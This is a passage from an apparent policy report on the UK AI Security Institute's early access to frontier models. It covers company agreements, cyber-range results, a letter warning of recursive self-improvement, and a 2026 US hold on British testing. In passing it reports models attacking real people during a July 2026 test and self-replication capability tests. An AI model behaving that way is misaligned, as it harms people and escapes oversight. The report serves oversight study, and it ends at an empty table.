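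This suggests that the memorandum had commercial value, but not that giving AISI access to models did. The project grew out of the part of the memorandum about public services, and Anthropic's announcement gives no sign that DSIT considered the company's record with AISI when choosing it. That record may still have reassured officials, since they were buying a system that would handle personal information and advise unemployed people.

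OpenAI already had a substantial British business before its memorandum. It had chosen the UK for its first international office two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner on AI Infrastructure and Deployment*. *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China* (Jackson, 2025) notes that the government's AI assistant, Humphrey, had launched that January using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Britain was among OpenAI's top three markets for paid subscribers and for developers building on its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI and UK government form partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). With so many British customers, OpenAI had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government whether or not AISI existed.

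Google had also made some of its largest promises before its December 2025 memorandum. The UK government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, mentions an earlier agreement to modernise government IT and a £5 billion investment in AI infrastructure and research. The new promise was an automated laboratory, due to open in 2026, that would use robots and Gemini to search for materials such as superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance.

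The 2025 memoranda therefore cannot have caused most of this business. The earlier promises of access, made in 2023, might have helped, but the companies had obvious commercial reasons to expand in Britain anyway.

These investments also make ministers keener to please the companies. In the same press release, the government said a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November 2025 alone. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, which sets out the pact, includes promoting AI exports and a closer partnership between CAISI and AISI. It therefore combines trade with safety testing, as the agreements with companies do.

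Critics worry that buying from these companies will make the government reluctant to regulate them. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that OpenAI might gain favourable policies if regulators came to depend on its tools. DESIblitz (2025) reported that critics called the government's July 2025 agreement with Google "dangerously naive". They feared that the public sector would become too reliant on private technology firms and that those firms would be harder for politicians to regulate.

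For now, the government can choose between suppliers. Engadget pointed out that the OpenAI memorandum did not stop ministers from accepting an offer from Anthropic, and DSIT later chose Anthropic for the GOV.UK assistant. But with this choice, the government depends more on the industry as a whole than on any one company, and a law on frontier testing would apply to all its main suppliers at once.

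### Jobs, grants and lobbying

Two years after announcing the first promises of access, Sunak asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) for advice on becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies that had made those promises. ACOBA vetted jobs that former ministers wanted to take. Its letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), is the most detailed official assessment of a possible conflict of interest in this area.

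ACOBA found no suggestion that Sunak had taken any decision or action in office in expectation of the job. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to Anthropic, and the government's agreements with the company came after he left office. Outside large events, he had met Anthropic only once, at the Downing Street discussion with several companies where the chief executives reportedly promised access. Sunak told ACOBA that Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up.

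The committee noted that Sunak had introduced policies that could be seen as benefiting a company such as Anthropic, and that his appointment might appear to give the company unfair access to government during an intense debate about how to regulate AI. It told him not to use privileged information from his time in office. It also told him not to lobby the government for Anthropic, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government work for two years after leaving office. Anthropic agreed to keep his role internal.

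The two-year restrictions ended in July 2026, but the ban on using privileged information had no end date. As an MP, Sunak was also subject to Parliament's ban on paid lobbying.

This is fairly good evidence against a corrupt bargain. The access Sunak announced covered three rival companies, and ACOBA gave its advice more than a year after he left office. But ACOBA relied largely on what Sunak, the Cabinet Office and Anthropic told it. It was also judging only one appointment, so its finding cannot show whether the prospect of well-paid work in the AI industry makes ministers and officials more sympathetic to the industry.

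That concern also applies to AISI's own staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent even though it pays less than the private sector. Some of its staff came from the companies, and the higher pay there gives others a reason to consider joining them. Testers who might want a job at a company have some reason not to antagonise it. But finding a serious fault in a company's model is also a good way to impress a future employer. AISI could hardly do its work without people who understand how the companies build their systems.

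Companies also fund some of AISI's research. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, an AISI programme that funds research on keeping advanced AI safe and under human control, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Microsoft also contributed, bringing the programme's total funding to more than £27 million, and the programme was supporting 60 projects in eight countries. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists a Google DeepMind scientist, Sydney Levine, on the programme's advisory board, alongside academics and the head of an independent research group.

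OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the programme's total and pays for research rather than for AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. It would be a poor way to buy a favourable test result, and AISI published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models later that year. The company gains some goodwill and association with respected researchers. It may also benefit from the research results, since it needs better ways to control its own models.

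Lobbying is harder to trace. Britain's statutory lobbying register covers consultants who lobby ministers and senior officials for paying clients, but not a company's own employees. Anthropic told ACOBA that senior staff such as members of its policy team would handle its dealings with the British government, so those conversations would not appear in the register. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but usually describe the subject in a few words. An entry might show that a minister met an AI company to discuss regulation, but not whether the company mentioned its cooperation with AISI as a reason not to change the law.

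## What the government learns and what it can influence

The government learns from early access what new models can do, especially with their safeguards off. In 2026 that information contributed to official warnings to businesses and to the Prime Minister's evidence to Parliament. AISI can also influence the companies through advice, shared test tools, publicity and its connections to ministers. There is much less evidence that it has done so, apart from the repairs to safeguards that companies have described.

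### What early access adds

AISI's head start over the public can be very short. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, so officials had about a week's notice at most.

A week gives the government enough time to brief ministers, but not to prepare banks or hospitals for a new kind of attack. It gains more time by seeing the model without its safeguards. Criminals who use a closed model have to get past its safeguards, but anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only about half a year, so testing a frontier model without safeguards gives the government some idea of what criminals may be able to do once open-weight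 models catch up.

AISI would still get most of that warning if it tested each model on launch day, provided the company switched off the safeguards. The government would lose days of warning without access before release, but could lose months without access to the unprotected version.

Ministers could learn some of this without AISI. OpenAI itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. Private testers also publish results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had already shown a sharp rise in hacking ability, though the model solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges. But neither company is as disinterested as a government tester, and the government could not have chosen what they tested.

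Ministers were already using this kind of information in April 2026. That month the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders published the same month, two ministers warned that AI was starting to do work that had previously needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). A minister later told the House of Lords that very few organisations besides AISI had been able to use Mythos and Fable ahead of their release.

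Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* notes that the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event after Mythos uncovered thousands of new vulnerabilities. A discovery on that scale would have caused some of the alarm among ministers even if AISI had not tested the model.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's broadest account of what it has learned is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The main result was that AISI tested more than 30 models and found improvement in every area it had examined, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*.

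In cybersecurity, models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks by late 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. Models could also complete more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023.

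In biology, the report found that the best models outscored experts with PhDs on questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. On loss of control, it found that success rates in simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI did not think models could yet do this in real conditions. Safeguards had also improved, as the fortyfold difference in jailbreaking effort between two models showed, but AISI still jailbroke every system it tested.

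A long series of tests gives ministers an estimate of how fast AI abilities are growing, which no single test can provide. AISI could probably have produced much of that estimate from models that were already public, as some independent evaluators do. It also needed no special access to models to find that about a third of British people surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year. AISI depended most on the companies' cooperation to test safeguards, and to test dangerous abilities that safeguards would otherwise hide.

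The figures also went out of date quickly. The report said that a model first completed an expert-level cyber task in 2025. Four months after the report was published, Mythos Preview was completing most such tasks.

### Zero Energy

The clearest case of a test leading to official action began with Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network for an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design.

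AISI planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier cyber ranges. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range had stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model had to discover its own. The testers gave the models no help and turned off their cyber safeguards.

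| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solution | No solution |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and most headlines reported these figures. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

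How the models succeeded may matter more than how quickly. AISI said both Astra models had carried out original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Defenders can prepare for known techniques much more easily than for an attacker who invents new ones for $168.

#### What the test left out

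Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. AISI therefore could not tell whether the models would have escaped detection, kept their access or caused real damage. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI also made a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. Although the models had no login details, they effectively began as attackers who were already inside the network. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can take over a network from within than that it can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

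AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

The result also surprised AISI, even though it had already revised its forecasts upwards several times that year. Henry de Zoete, one of its directors, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI's stated mission is to minimise surprise. Access lets it measure the models it receives, but it still has to predict what the next one will be able to do.

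#### How the NCSC responded

The NCSC responded on 1 December, the day AISI published. It could respond that quickly partly because it had helped with the range. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, it argued that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. It called the results a significant step up, but warned that they did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation today. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the details.

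The NCSC was less reassuring about ordinary organisations. It judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fail to meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security scheme, or its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but that only helps if they react in time. The NCSC also expected open models to reach a similar level during 2027, and said that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

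The NCSC advised organisations to take anything off the internet that does not need to be there, and to install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days. It also advised them to replace or disconnect old systems that they can no longer patch or monitor. It recommended stronger logins, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

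The most urgent advice concerns the boundary with the internet, but the models in Zero Energy had no internet access and started inside the network. The NCSC must have based that advice largely on its general expertise and on attacks that organisations had reported. A week earlier, it had described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and that their tools gave them no new abilities.

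The two statements are consistent because they cover different periods. Incident reports show what criminals are doing now, and AISI's tests of unprotected models suggest what criminals may do in 2027. The NCSC would have given much the same advice without Zero Energy, but it would have had a weaker case for urgency and no basis for setting a date.

### The letter of 29 November

Two days before AISI published the Zero Energy results, its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about a larger danger. The government published their four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the next day. Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript.

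The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them, and that the harm could be significant.

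In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote more bluntly that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The newspaper also attributed to the letter the judgement that recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer in recent months, but in the transcript that is Burnham's own comment, and it is more confident than the passages he read out.

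The letter can't have been based only on testing models before release. A test can show that a model is good at programming or research, but not how much of a company's research the model is doing. AISI can learn that only from company disclosures, conversations with staff or internal records. The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham had formed his view from talks with AISI and with the heads of AI companies.

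#### What Burnham did with it

On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement that humans must stay in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists his four proposed guardrails, which cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. He told the committee that independent experts might be able to work inside the companies. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

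This was a marked change. *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, by Manthorpe, found before Burnham took office in July that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

The letter was only one of several causes. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. A cyber attack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. The letter gave him an official, technical judgement to quote, which probably made his warning easier to defend, but he was already moving towards giving one.

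### How AISI can influence a company

The government's best-documented influence is through advice on safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described repairs they made after AISI broke their defences. AISI's influence is less clear in a more recent example. OpenAI told The Guardian that, after AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it released the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. Thesis9, which reports this, notes that it matches the system card. OpenAI did not say that AISI's findings had prompted the changes, and it had good reason to make them anyway because it considered the model a critical cyber risk.

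#### Inspect and shared standards

AISI can also influence how other people test models through Inspect, its free, open-source software for running evaluations. A tester provides a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow (which may include using tools), and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test on whichever model the tester chooses and records what happened. This saves each organisation from building its own system and makes it easier to repeat a test on another model.

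Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including in the United States, and they think it could become the industry standard. Every government and private evaluator a company deals with might then build tests in much the same way, which would give the company some reason to prepare for them. This influence would be real but indirect, and there appears to be no documented case of a company changing a model because of Inspect. Inspect's advantage is that AISI can maintain it without any company's permission.

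Formal standards could have a similar effect. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that AISI's evaluation of Mythos had attracted interest from other countries, and that Britain would in July publish best practice on evaluations. Burnham has since asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If several large countries adopted these standards, a company would find them harder to ignore than advice from Britain alone.

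#### Publicity and ministers

A published finding can oblige a company to respond publicly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI published responses after the July 2026 incident. OpenAI said AISI had told it on 3 August, the day before the report came out, which left it little time to influence the wording. But responding to a report is easier than changing a product, and much of OpenAI's response was about how evaluators should run such tests.

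AISI also has unusually good access to the centre of government. In September 2026 Jade Leung, already an adviser to the Prime Minister, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). When AISI is worried about something, a minister can raise it with a chief executive. Burnham did this when he called Amodei and Hassabis and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research and how concerned they were about the pace of progress.

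No company has announced a change as a result of those calls. The companies also influence the government, helping to shape its view of the risks they have to answer for. Burnham told MPs that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed, and that his announcement had come partly from those conversations.

### What AISI cannot see or stop

AISI can't veto a release, so all of these methods depend on persuasion. A company can still launch its model on schedule after listening to the advice, responding to publicity and speaking with the Prime Minister.

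AISI also sees little of what happens before a model is nearly ready for release. None of the published agreements promises that AISI can observe training or test a model before the company's own staff start using it. OpenAI says a model must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, but the company runs that evaluation itself. Google DeepMind's memorandum does promise information about signs that AI progress is speeding up, though the company decides what to share.

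This gap matters more if, as AISI's directors wrote to Burnham, the main danger is that companies will use AI to build better AI. A model could do much of that work before anyone prepares it for sale, so pre-deployment testing would begin too late. Burnham raised the possibility of placing independent experts inside the companies, which might help, but no company has agreed to this with AISI. Liam Byrne, an MP on the Liaison Committee, complained at the same session that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

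Even for models about to launch, AISI depends on what companies offer. All three models in the Zero Energy results came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other companies' models later, but for now ministers can't compare OpenAI with its rivals on the hardest range. A company can also withhold a model altogether, as Anthropic reportedly did in the autumn.

AISI's findings may be slow to reach Parliament. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to ask for an urgent meeting. It had first asked almost two months earlier, but AISI confirmed the request only that week. MPs are supposed to judge whether the voluntary arrangement works, but they know much less about it than ministers do.

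### Expertise without authority

Supporters argue that the arrangement has given the British state expertise that few governments have. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Burnham called it a "global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak with creating it. Taylor is more guarded in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), writing that AISI keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China but is treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

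The government would keep some of this expertise if it lost access. Staff who know how to build a range like Zero Energy could still test open-weight models and public products, and the NCSC could still use their judgement. But the staff learned much of what they know by working on unreleased and unprotected models, and some might leave to join the companies if that work stopped.

Critics reply that knowing about a danger is of limited use to a government that can't make anyone reduce it. Ritchie argues that AI is now as capable as Labour had in mind in 2024, when it promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and that Burnham should deliver them. In a Commons debate recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP suggested that voluntary commitments were not enough. The minister answered that existing regulations apply where people use AI, and that the government had taken new powers over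 chatbots. Those rules would not help AISI obtain a model before release.

Leung raised a related worry from inside government, telling The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moves compared with the institutions that have to respond.

The critics' argument is weakest on cyber attacks, because the government can warn British organisations, fund their defences and regulate essential services without any power over OpenAI. Burnham's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, would require operators of such services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Several months' notice of what criminals may soon be able to do is valuable for this work even if AISI never changes a model.

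The argument is much stronger on loss of control. If a company's AI begins to improve itself faster than people can oversee it, British hospitals and banks can't protect themselves by installing updates. Someone would have to slow or change the work inside the company, and the government can currently only ask the company to do this.

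## The American hold on British access in September 2026

AISI's access to unreleased models depends on the US government as well as the companies, because most of the companies are American. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Three weeks later, it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. British ministers announced in October that the hold was over. In November, OpenAI gave AISI a model before launch, but it is less clear whether Anthropic did.

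### Washington's growing role in releases

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. It called the new policy a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

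An agreement to test models does not by itself give officials a say over who else may see them. The White House began to influence who could see models in June. President Trump signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order said this would not become a licensing regime. But later that month, OpenAI executives said the voluntary process did not exist yet, according to a press article from the time, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

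By then the administration had placed an export control order on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold) reports that Anthropic responded by pulling both models. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

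Fable 5 returned in July. Access to Mythos 5 was narrower, with Anthropic restoring it for "a set of US organizations" after the government approved, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page. AISI's testers were running Mythos 5 in late July, so the June order evidently did not shut them out for long.

OpenAI received a request instead of an order from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Gold reports that OpenAI agreed.

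According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the administration was dictating by mid-July which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the White House still described participation as voluntary. On 4 August the White House met technology leaders to finalise a security review for models before release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) noted that the review would cover only closed models, and that nobody knew when, or whether, the White House would publish the details. When Anthropic was preparing Mythos 5.1 that month, it had recently lost two products to a government order, and the rules for avoiding another such order were still unpublished.

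### Mythos 5.1 launches without British tests

Anthropic released one new model on 1 September under two names. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted users. In its announcement, quoted by Stan, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

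About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar American organisations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The newspaper's sources, whom Ticong (2026) also cites in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, said the decision caused concern in Whitehall and inside AISI.

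Kelly described this as the first time AISI had missed the tests before an Anthropic release. AISI had also missed them for Claude 3 in 2024, but early access had since become normal. Other companies were still giving AISI early access in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

#### What AISI missed

Because Fable 5.1 was on public sale, AISI could have started testing the underlying model on launch day like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on. It had also lost the chance to report anything before the launch.

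The safeguards mattered a good deal for this model, which had the strongest hacking abilities of any Anthropic had released, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In one test, Anthropic gave the model crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic ran the card's tests of hacking ability itself, with the safeguards off.

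Outside groups tested other things. METR examined how far the model could automate AI research and concluded that it probably could not do so fully and reliably on frontier projects lasting several weeks. Three firms attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and one of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. These attacks give some evidence of how well the public version resists misuse, but they don't measure what an attacker could do with the unprotected model. AISI's simulated networks are designed to measure that, so AISI's absence left a gap in the outside testing described in the card.

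The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In the same article, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the news "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious".

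### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations in New York. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

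A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported this justification. The official added that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

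The security argument makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before those flaws are fixed, so a government might reasonably want to repair its own systems before more people get the model. But AISI is a small group of testers with its own secrecy rules, and it helps find weaknesses in the model's safeguards. Anthropic was also about to sell Mythos 5.1 to the public, with safeguards that might have failed. Keeping it from AISI for a few weeks would have done little to protect American systems unless officials doubted that AISI could keep the model secure. The July incident, in which models attacked real people during a British test, might have given them such doubts, but the official did not mention it.

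The claim of a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Mythos 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before their release earlier in the year. The official may have meant only that the United States always went first, so British testers could have followed on those occasions. Going second is still a serious handicap when the company sets the launch date, because an American review that lasts until shortly before the launch leaves AISI no time to test.

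The request looks more like an extension of the White House's controls on powerful cyber models than a dispute between the American and British testing institutes. The cyber director's office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. The request did not come from CAISI, which had published a joint evaluation of a Chinese model with AISI two months before the request. It also fit poorly with the two countries' technology pact, in which they promised a closer partnership between their institutes.

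#### How the companies and AISI responded

Neither company would discuss the request with reporters, and the White House did not answer reporters' questions. Stan reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

Accounts differ on how many models the companies withheld. Kelly took the request to cover the models launched on 22 September, and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Kelly had asked both companies for confirmation but had no answer when the article appeared. According to Stan's summary, Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, and gave Mythos 5.1 as its example. The evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it withheld Opus 5.5, and these reports do not show whether OpenAI complied.

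### Why Anthropic left AISI out

Anthropic has given no public reason for keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The three plausible explanations are pressure from Washington, the July incident and a lack of time before the launch.

American pressure is the explanation with the most evidence. Politico linked the White House request to Mythos 5.1, and a British official confirmed the report. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have the model. The company had also brought Mythos 5 back on similar terms in the summer, with American organisations first and only after official approval. ENISA's exclusion also suggests American pressure, since ENISA had no part in the British test that went wrong.

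The evidence is weak on when the White House made the request. Press reports place it before 24 September but do not say whether it had been made by the time Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. The official's reference to a standing policy suggests that it had, or at least that Anthropic already knew what the US government wanted. Anthropic may instead have decided to be careful without being asked, after the export control order in June.

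Some readers suspected that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its report on the July incident. IBTimes UK put the two events together in its headline, but noted that Anthropic had not connected them. The timing fits, because AISI had named Mythos 5 as the worst offender four weeks before the launch. However, according to TechSpot, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations after the incidents that it and others had disclosed, and later restarted them. If the pause fell in August, it could have used up the days that AISI needed, without any intent to punish AISI.

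Anthropic said uncertainty arising from the incidents led it to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But it kept working with AISI on the investigation throughout the autumn, and let British researchers study Mythos 5.1 itself for the report they published on 23 October. It would hardly have done this if it had wanted to punish AISI or no longer trusted it with dangerous models. A pause in cyber tests also would not explain why AISI had no early access for its work on biology, safeguards or loss of control.

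A rushed launch is the least convincing of the three explanations. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days before release, and AISI can complete its lightest set of tests in a few days. AISI had accepted short windows before, including for Mythos 5. If time had been the only problem, Anthropic could have handed over the less protected version on launch day, but the Financial Times reported a week later that AISI was still excluded.

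American pressure is therefore the best explanation, though it remains unproven because of the missing date. The July incident could also have played a smaller role, by making officials in Washington warier of British testing or Anthropic less inclined to argue on AISI's behalf.

### The reversal in October

The hold ended a few weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

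The British government confirmed the change the next day. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, according to *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

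Narayan had good reason for caution. Neither Reuters nor Stan reports any written terms for the reversal. It is unclear whether American officials still test first, how long they may take, or whether the change covers versions with the safeguards off. The White House imposed the hold through an informal request and could make another just as easily.

It is also unclear why the American administration reversed the hold. The Telegraph said that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and Narayan credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology bosses together. British lobbying may well have worked, but ministers had an interest in saying so. American policy was also changing. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters interpreted the two decisions as signs of a softer attitude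 towards AI safety. The administration may also have finished examining the September models, which would have removed its stated reason for the hold.

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK" but reported that the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. In the speech that confirmed AISI's access, Narayan also set up a task force to protect government computer systems from AI-driven attacks. Two pilot projects had already used frontier models to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots, work that depends on Britain having access to such models.

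### British access since October

The clearest evidence that early access resumed is AISI's four-day test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which ended on 13 November, four days before OpenAI published the system card. The Zero Energy results of 1 December do not show this on their own, because they appeared two weeks after the launch and AISI could have received the model on launch day.

Four days leaves time for little more than AISI's lightest tests. AISI may have had so little time because the United States used some of the period before launch for its own review, but it is equally possible that OpenAI was in a hurry. AISI did at least receive the model with its cyber safeguards turned off.

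The October study shows that AISI had deep access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within weeks of their launches. However, this access came after release and was for an investigation that Anthropic had its own reasons to support.

Anthropic's next model, released in November as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, would be a better test of the reversal. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to "vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists", and its product page has dropped the statement that only American organisations can have it. That suggests Washington had relaxed its limits on foreign customers, or that Anthropic had agreed a new way of vetting them. But the page does not name any outside testers, so it does not show that AISI had the model before launch. The Zero Energy results do not show this either, because they cover only OpenAI models.

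| Model | Launch in 2026 | British access before launch | British access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
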